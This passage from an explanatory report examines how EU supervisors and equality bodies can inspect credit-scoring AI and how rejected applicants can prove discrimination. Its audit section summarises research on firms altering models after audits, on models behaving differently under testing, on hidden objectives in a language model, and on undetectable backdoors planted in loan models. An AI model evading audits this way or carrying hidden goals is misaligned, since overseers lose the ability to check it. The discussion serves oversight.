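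Reuse also depends on the quality of existing practices. According to Linklaters, the European Central Bank found only a few firms that effectively applied their data management standards to AI and adapted them to the needs of AI models. There is also a lot to supervise, since 92% of EU banks already use AI, according to the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), though for many purposes besides credit scoring.

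### Who inspects a lender

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national authority that supervises a bank's finances is also the market surveillance authority for the high-risk AI the bank sells or uses in its financial services. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. National supervisors of banks in the euro area's joint supervision system should pass anything relevant on to the European Central Bank.

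Supervision is less clearly divided for the scoring company in the running example, which isn't a bank. Its scoring system is "used by financial institutions", so the financial supervisor can examine it at those institutions. But the company may also sell scores to telephone operators and landlords, whom a different authority would normally oversee, and the two authorities could then reach different conclusions about the same model. If the score comes from a language-model system and one company made both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises that company, while the bank that uses the system stays under its national authority. Financial supervisors still oversee systems that banks themselves provide.

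Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many were late. Italy's AI law of September 2025 confirms the role of the Bank of Italy and the supervisors for securities markets and insurance. Ireland included its central bank in its list in 2025. A Finnish law that took effect in January 2026 includes the country's financial supervisor among the authorities.

The German government's draft implementing law gave the task to BaFin, the federal financial supervisor. BaFin had already warned banks and insurers in August 2024 that AI must not lead to unjustified discrimination. Its December 2025 guidance on the IT risks of AI deals with security and resilience and gives lenders little help with bias.

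In Sweden, a government inquiry proposed that the post and telecoms authority lead market surveillance, with the data protection authority and the financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, sharing responsibility for high-risk AI. Colliander (2026) reports in *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* that Finansinspektionen supported its part of the plan. The government intended to give Finansinspektionen the task and proposed more money for the agency in the 2026 spring budget. Finansinspektionen announced that it would also use AI and advanced data analysis in its own supervision in 2026, particularly against money laundering and fraud.

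### What an inspector may demand

Article 74 gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks. Access may be remote, for example through an interface that lets the inspector's computer query the provider's. The general EU regulation on market surveillance also lets inspectors arrive unannounced, obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. Legislators wrote these powers with physical products in mind.

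Inspectors can get access to source code only as a last resort. They must give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. If the system is a learned model, the inspector may learn little from the code, because the program that fits several hundred decision trees is often a standard one that anyone can download, and the trees are in a separate file of numbers.

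Oddly, Article 74 does not mention that file, whereas Annex VII of the Act, which governs notified bodies, expressly gives them access to trained models and their parameters as a last resort. Authorities should still be able to obtain the file under Article 74, because the general regulation already lets them demand technical information and access to embedded software. But a provider could argue that the legislators left trained models out of Article 74 on purpose, so a supervisor would do well to request "the trained model" by name.

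Under the 2024 version of Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights could directly request documentation under the Act. Since July 2026, their requests go to the market surveillance authority, which must give them access without undue delay and obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Parliament and Council also widened the right to cover "any information or documentation" and required the public bodies and the authority to help each other. The public bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question a bank directly.

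This change helps an equality body with a small legal team, which no longer has to argue with each bank alone. But the body now depends on a financial supervisor that may have other priorities, and "undue delay" is not a fixed deadline. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the bank has breached equality law or other duties protecting fundamental rights, the body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. This may be the most useful part of Article 77, since few equality bodies could test a credit model themselves.

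An authority that finds a breach can order the firm to correct the system, restrict its use or take it off the market. Under Article 99 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), fines for breaching most duties for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, and since July 2026 also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower of the two amounts applies, so a lender with a turnover of €5 million faces a maximum fine of €150,000.

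Article 99 lists the deployer's general duties in Article 26 among those that carry this maximum but leaves out Article 27, so a bank that never writes a fundamental rights impact assessment faces only whatever penalty its member state has set. The omission is strange because descriptions of the Act feature this duty prominently.

### What documents can establish

A thorough inspector would start with the file, because a good file is quick to check and hard to invent afterwards. Contradictions in it are especially informative. For example, the company may claim that it chose its measure before seeing any results, while the document recording that choice is dated a week after the test. The inspector can find this contradiction without examining the model.

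An inspector who also has the data can repeat the company's tests. Suppose the file lists approval rates of 84% for men and 78% for women in the testing data. The inspector can run the same records through the model and check whether the rates match. The inspector can also calculate measures that the company left out and count how many past borrowers from each group the company used.

All of this requires the right data, but nobody has to understand the trees. Any survey answers on ethnic origin will often be gone, because Article 4a requires the bank to delete them. The inspector then finds totals, an access log and a deletion log, and can't recalculate the gap. Article 4a's permission covers providers and deployers, so an authority that wants to collect such data itself needs a basis in other law. A supervisor may have a better chance than a private bank of getting a national statistics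 office to match applicants with official records, as the Dutch auditors did for student grants.

### What queries can establish

Black-box access is enough for a simple model. The small formula for $z$ has a constant and two weights, so three well-chosen test applications reveal all three numbers exactly, and a fourth confirms that the formula contains nothing else. A model made of several hundred trees has thousands of branches, too many for a short list of test applications to reveal.

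How many queries the inspector needs depends on how rare the problem is. If a hidden rule affects a share $q$ of applications, the chance that $n$ random queries all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a rule affects one application in 1,000, an inspector who submits 3,000 queries has a 5% chance of missing it. A computer can submit that many in minutes. If the rule affects one in 100,000, the inspector needs about 300,000 queries for the same chance, which is still practical for a credit score but slow and expensive for a large language model. The inspector may also trigger the rule without noticing, since one odd score doesn't stand out among thousands. Paired applications help because the inspector can compare the two scores in each pair.

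Queries are less reliable if the provider is dishonest. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot, Erwan Le Merrer and colleagues studied a firm that may change its model after an audit as long as the new version still gives the audited answers. They proved that if the model can fit any data, no method of choosing queries estimates the gap between groups better than random sampling. Their experiments on popular types of model confirmed that high-capacity ones are particularly hard to audit robustly. A firm can't make such a hidden change to the small formula, because any change to the postcode's weight would alter the answers the inspector already has. Opacity therefore makes cheating easier, in addition to making the model hard to read.

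A model may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use. The inspector's best protection against this is the bank's own log. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the bank must keep the logs that are under its control. If the inspector resubmits 1,000 past applications and the scores don't match those on record, either the provider has connected the inspector to another version of the model or the model uses something that isn't in the file. This check works only if the logs hold enough detail to rebuild the inputs, so it is worth checking that first.

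### What full access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors should be able to look inside a model and see the code, data and documents behind it. Access to the internals lets an auditor search systematically for failures that a black-box tester has to guess at. If the model uses decision trees, software can list every branch that tests a postcode and search for pairs of applications where changing only the postcode changes the decision. If it is a neural network, the auditor can check whether its intermediate numbers separate one group from another.

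There is some experimental evidence that this helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't establish which kind mattered more. A credit score is also much simpler than a language model. Still, the experiment gives a supervisor some reason to ask for the training data, which the successful teams had and which Article 74 provides without any special conditions.

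Even a skilled inspector with full access to a model may be unable to find a backdoor, a secret way to change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and two colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can hide one. One of their examples is a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody can find such a backdoor by querying the model in any realistic amount of time. For certain types of model, even someone with the complete model and its training data can't find it.

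A backdoor of this kind would let a few insiders get loans they should not have. It is a poor tool for discriminating against a group, because discrimination in lending has to affect many ordinary applicants, which changes their approval rates. An inspector who knows the applicants' groups can therefore measure a large gap in refusals without examining the model, and can then require the bank to justify it. This makes the model's opacity less of an obstacle to enforcement than it appears, even though an inspector will never be able to certify that several hundred trees contain no unfair rule. To measure a gap by ethnic origin, however, the inspector needs data on applicants' ethnic origin, which the source code does not contain.

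### Whether self-assessment with later inspection can work

Critics object first that firms assess their own systems. FRA concludes from its interviews that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent bodies with enough money, staff and knowledge of fundamental rights. In the preamble to the Act, the legislators explained that they relied on providers because existing certifiers had experience in product safety, whereas the risks here are of a different kind. They presented the limit on outside assessment as suitable for "an initial phase". That was a fair defence in 2024, but it will weaken each year if nobody trains certifiers to assess these risks.

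New York's experience suggests that an outside audit is no guarantee either. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports. Many of the others may have had no duty to publish, because employers can decide that a tool has too little influence on their decisions to be covered by the law. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law. European lenders have less discretion, because the profiling rule in Article 6 prevents them from arguing that their credit score is only a minor input.

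The shortage of expertise is harder to answer. Financial supervisors know credit models better than any other public authority does, and some have spent years approving the models that banks use to calculate capital, which is a strong argument for giving them the job. But they are less used to asking whom a model's errors harm. Equality bodies know discrimination law but rarely employ anyone who can query a model. The two can work together under Article 77, but only if the supervisor makes time for it. Some supervisors have begun to build the knowledge they lack. The French ACPR, for example, has done detailed work on fairness.

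The third complaint is that the Act sets no limit on how much bias a credit-scoring system may show. A bank with a 6-point gap between men and women can't tell whether it will pass, and an inspector who objects can't point to a limit. A fixed threshold would be easier to enforce, but legislators would have had to choose among conflicting measures of bias, and banks would then aim to stay just under it. It could also penalise a lender with a well-justified gap while clearing another with a smaller, unjustified one.

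Supervisors can manage without a legal threshold because, unlike any single lender, they can compare many lenders. They could ask every bank for approval and default rates by sex and age, calculated in the same way. If nine banks in a market reported gaps of 2 to 4 percentage points and the tenth reported 12, supervisors would know to send their few specialists to the tenth. That bank would have to explain its gap, though it might have a sound reason, such as a different kind of customer.

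## Proving discrimination as a rejected applicant

Suppose a Roma woman from the mostly Roma district applies to the bank for a loan of €10,000. She has a steady job and no missed payments, and the bank refuses her online within seconds. She suspects that her ethnic origin played a part, but all she has is the refusal message.

That message is weak evidence. In the trial-year example, including postcodes in the score doubled the district's refusal rate. If she initially saw a 10% chance that the bank's score included postcodes, her refusal should raise her estimate only to about 18%, which is too low for any court to presume discrimination.

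### Where she can complain

| Where she turns | What she may get | What she can't count on |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Reasons, a human review, perhaps the loan | Refusal rates for other applicants |
| Data protection authority | An order that the bank answer her properly; a fine for the bank | Compensation, or a ruling under equality law |
| Equality body | Advice and support; in some countries an investigation or a lawsuit | A binding decision |
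| Market surveillance authority | An inspection and a corrected score | Compensation, or a decision on her own case |
| Court | A finding of discrimination and compensation | Help with collecting evidence |

A rejected applicant should start with the bank, because its answer is useful with every other body she approaches. The GDPR normally gives the bank one month to answer a request for her data and an explanation of the automated decision. But national deadlines for discrimination claims can be short, so she shouldn't wait for one body to finish before she approaches the next.

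If the bank's answer is inadequate, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, which can order the bank to give a better one and must tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing. Only a court can award her compensation under the GDPR. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, though the damage need not be serious.

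Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. The European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes such complaints as essential to enforcement, but the supervisor only has to take them into account in its work. Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, there will also seldom be a breach to report. The right office may be hard to find, since in April 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is not meant for these complaints, because it covers only systems that the AI Office supervises.

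A complaint to the supervisor could still change the score. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supervisor that finds a breach in a system that endangers fundamental rights must order a correction within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, it can also require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers fundamental rights. Future applicants would benefit from a corrected score, but the rejected applicant would not get compensation for the loan she lost.

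An equality body can do more for an individual. The Finnish applicant whom Svea Ekonomi refused won after the country's ombudsman took up his case. In Sweden, the equality ombudsman sued the airline Braathens on behalf of a passenger who believed his ethnic origin was the reason staff had singled him out for an extra security check. The airline agreed to pay the 10,000 kronor (about €1,000) that the ombudsman claimed, but denied discrimination. Swedish law at the time let the court order payment without deciding whether the airline had discriminated. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that when a defendant agrees to pay but denies discrimination, the Race Equality Directive entitles the claimant to have a court decide whether it occurred. A bank sued under the directive therefore can't avoid a ruling on discrimination just by paying.

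The money at stake is usually modest. If a rejected applicant borrows €10,000 elsewhere at 12% instead of 7%, she pays about €500 more in the first year. For most people, a lawsuit over that sum makes sense only if somebody else pays for the lawyer and the statistician. The directive requires sanctions to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but leaves the amounts to national law.

### How the burden of proof shifts

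In a discrimination case, the applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. If she does, the bank must prove that it did not discriminate. The French-language article *Les conséquences du renversement de la charge de la preuve* describes this mechanism as lightening the victim's burden without removing it.

Once the burden of proof has shifted in a direct discrimination claim, the bank must show that neither the applicant's origin nor an inseparable proxy affected the score, for instance by providing a list of the inputs and the results of paired tests. If the claim is of indirect discrimination, the bank must either disprove the disadvantage to Roma or justify it.

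When nobody has recorded applicants' ethnic origin, the burden of proof may decide the case. An applicant who bears it will probably lose because she can't show a gap between ethnic groups, but if the burden shifts to the bank, a bank that never tested its score will struggle to show that there is no gap. Kalus writes that limited access to AI models makes the claimant's burden almost impossible to meet, so much depends on how little evidence a court will require before shifting it.

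### *Danfoss* and the pay system nobody could see into

The Court of Justice first dealt with this problem in 1989, in a case about the Danish company Danfoss. According to the Czech government office's summary, *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, the company added individual supplements to its employees' basic pay for mobility, training and length of service. A union acting for two women showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. It could not show why, because women at the firm had no way to find out what caused the difference.

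The Court called the pay system "totally lacking in transparency". In such a case, if a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. Otherwise she would have no effective legal protection, because she can establish only the average difference.

The Court then considered each criterion. Danfoss could reward mobility, in the sense of adapting to changing hours and workplaces, if this was important for the employee's particular tasks. It could not use mobility to measure the quality of work if women then systematically earned less, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. Danfoss could reward length of service without special justification.

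### *Meister* and the refusal to disclose

Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia in 1961, applied twice for the same kind of job at the German company Speech Design. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company hired.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), a press summary, reports that EU law gave Meister no right to that information. The Court had already reached this conclusion in *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland*, in which a teacher who was turned down for a training place wanted details of his competitors. But in *Meister* it added that a refusal to disclose anything can be one of the facts that lead a court to presume discrimination. The German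 court also had to consider that Speech Design did not dispute Meister's qualifications and had twice declined to interview her.

The law firm Claeys & Engels doubted at the time whether national courts would shift the burden on this ground, and noted that the successful applicant has a right to privacy. The doubt was reasonable, given that Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013 for insufficient indications of discrimination.

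### Whether the two cases fit an opaque credit score

There is a good argument that *Danfoss* applies to lending. An applicant can't work out how several hundred decision trees produce a score, just as the women in that case couldn't work out how their employer set their pay, and in both situations the defendant can investigate much more easily. A later case about piecework, *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), supports the comparison. The Court held that a difference in average pay proves little by itself, because people produce different amounts, but that the employer may have to disprove discrimination if nobody can identify the factors behind the pay rates. Loan applicants also differ, in income and debts, and it may be impossible to say how an opaque score weighs those differences.

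A lender would reply that the union in *Danfoss* had figures for a whole group. The lack of transparency excused the women from explaining the pay gap but not from showing that it existed. A bank that sends applicants individual reasons can also deny that its score is "totally" opaque. If opacity alone were enough, every refused applicant could make the bank disprove discrimination. Banks might then collect ethnic data about all their customers to defend themselves, which the strict limits in Article 4a are meant to prevent.

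The lender's reply is convincing about the missing figures. *Danfoss* will probably be of little help to an applicant unless they can show a large gap. The argument about individual reasons is weaker, because letters giving such reasons don't explain a gap between groups. Once the burden of proof has shifted, opacity hurts the bank, which may have to justify individual inputs, as Danfoss did, and can't easily do so if it doesn't know what they contribute.

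*Meister* is easier to apply to credit because one of the directives the Court interpreted, the Race Equality Directive, covers loans as well as jobs. An applicant for credit is also in a stronger position than Meister was, because the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of an automated decision. A bank that withholds the explanation breaks the law, whereas EU law did not oblige Speech Design to disclose the file.

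However, a court can hardly blame a bank for withholding figures it doesn't have, and a bank asked how many Roma it refused can truthfully say it doesn't know. The applicant should instead ask for refusal rates by postcode. Every lender can calculate these from its own records, and privacy is a poor reason to withhold them because rates for a whole district identify nobody.

### How to get figures for a group

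Applicants can compare experiences, but they can't calculate a refusal rate from complaints alone. If 50 people from the district report a refusal, they still don't know whether 100 or 1,000 of their neighbours applied. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA collected credit records from volunteers to find out how SCHUFA's score worked. It faced a related problem, because the volunteers were not a representative sample.

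A small random survey is more useful. Suppose a local association interviews 100 randomly chosen people from the district who applied to the bank, and 40 say it refused them. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true refusal rate is very probably above 30%, compared with 19% elsewhere. The association can also ask about ethnic origin with people's explicit consent, which is more clearly voluntary than consent given to a lender. The association still needs the bank's refusal rate elsewhere, and a few interviewees may not want to admit to a refusal.

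A court can fill some of these gaps by ordering disclosure, though its powers depend on national law. Irish courts can require a party to hand over a wide range of relevant documents, while German civil courts are traditionally more reluctant. The applicant's lawyer should also ask for something narrower than the whole model, such as a rescoring of her application without the postcode. If she then passes, she has shown, without any ethnic data, that the postcode caused the rejection. She would still have to link the postcode to ethnic origin, but census data or local knowledge might be enough for that.

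Equality bodies should soon have stronger investigative powers. Two EU directives, 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, set minimum standards for them, but only 2024/1499 is relevant to loans, since 2024/1500 concerns employment and self-employment. Directive 2024/1499 requires states to let equality bodies investigate suspected discrimination and obtain the information they need to do so. *The EU takes legal action against Member States*, by the disability rights network ENIL, summarises the other requirements, including independence, sufficient resources and, depending on national law, a role in court proceedings. Equinet urges states to go beyond these minimum standards in its *Legal Digest Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024).

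States had to write both directives into national law by 19 June 2026, and most missed the deadline. In July the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 of them, all but Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden, according to its *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. Some of the 22 may have adopted part of the rules, and some equality bodies already had strong powers, so the applicant needs to check what the equality body in her country can do.

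An equality body can also get the bank's AI Act documents through the supervisor, but it may not be free to pass them on. Article 77(4) places these documents under the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets. The body might learn from them that the scoring system leads to more refusals for Roma applicants, and still have to ask a judge to order the bank to produce the same documents before the rejected applicant can use them.

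Collective actions address the cost of suing. Under Directive 2020/1828, approved organisations such as consumer associations can sue for a group of consumers and seek an injunction, compensation or both. In the trial-year example, the bank refused loans to 100 applicants in the district because of their postcode. At €500 each, their losses come to €50,000, which could justify paying an expert. If the association presents the evidence it can reasonably obtain and shows that the bank holds further evidence, the court can order the bank to disclose it.

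The organisation may sue only over breaches of the EU laws on the directive's list, which does not include the Race Equality Directive. The list does include consumer credit law and the GDPR, so an organisation could probably base a claim on the ban on discrimination in Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that article has applied since 27 July 2026, more than a year before the duties that a lender might breach start to apply.

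### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. Under Article 3 of the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. The claimant would first have had to ask for it and present enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

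Under Article 4, a court would have presumed that the scoring company's fault caused an applicant's low score if she proved three things: the company had trained its model on data that did not meet the AI Act's requirements, this had probably influenced her score, and she was refused the loan because of the score. The company could have rebutted the presumption.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some members of the Parliament had called the directive premature and unnecessary, since the EU had just adopted the AI Act and a revised Product Liability Directive. Industry groups feared additional rules. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and argued that leaving liability to differing national laws would benefit large technology companies. Consumer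 organisations objected that without the directive, people harmed by AI would find it too hard to prove fault.

The Product Liability Directive cannot replace the withdrawn AI Liability Directive in a case like this one, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, and its preamble excludes liability for discrimination alone. The withdrawn directive would still have helped the applicant less than its supporters suggested. Equality law already shifts the burden of proof. She would have needed plausible facts to get a disclosure order, and no order could have produced ethnic data that the bank had never collected or had deleted. The main benefit would have been access to evidence from the scoring company, which she may be unable to sue under equality law because the bank, not the company, refused her the loan.

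### Whether a breach of the AI Act helps her

The AI Act does not itself give a rejected applicant a claim for compensation. Its preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves existing rights to compensation intact, so she has to rely on a breach of the Act in a claim under another area of law.

In an equality case, a breach of the AI Act can help lead the court to presume discrimination. If the scoring company used postcodes but never examined its data for bias, a judge may be more willing to require the bank to prove that it did not discriminate. The breach alone proves little, because an untested score may still be fair. Complete documentation does not protect a bank whose score discriminates.

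In some countries, including Germany, people can also claim damages from someone who breaches a law intended to protect them. It is unsettled whether Article 10 of the AI Act is such a law. The best precedent for the applicant is *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), in which the Court of Justice held that EU approval rules for cars also protect individual buyers. Buyers must therefore be able to get compensation for an illegal emissions device. The AI Act has a similar product-safety framework, and Article 10 mentions discrimination. A scoring company could cite *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants. The Court there left it largely to national law whether patients could claim damages from the body that had certified the manufacturer.

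Even if she wins that argument, she has to show that a proper examination for bias would have led to a different score and a loan. The withdrawn directive would have helped her prove the effect on the score. Without it, her best evidence is probably a corrected version of the model that approves her application. The refusal must also have come after 2 December 2027 and been based on a score from a system that Article 111(2) does not exempt.
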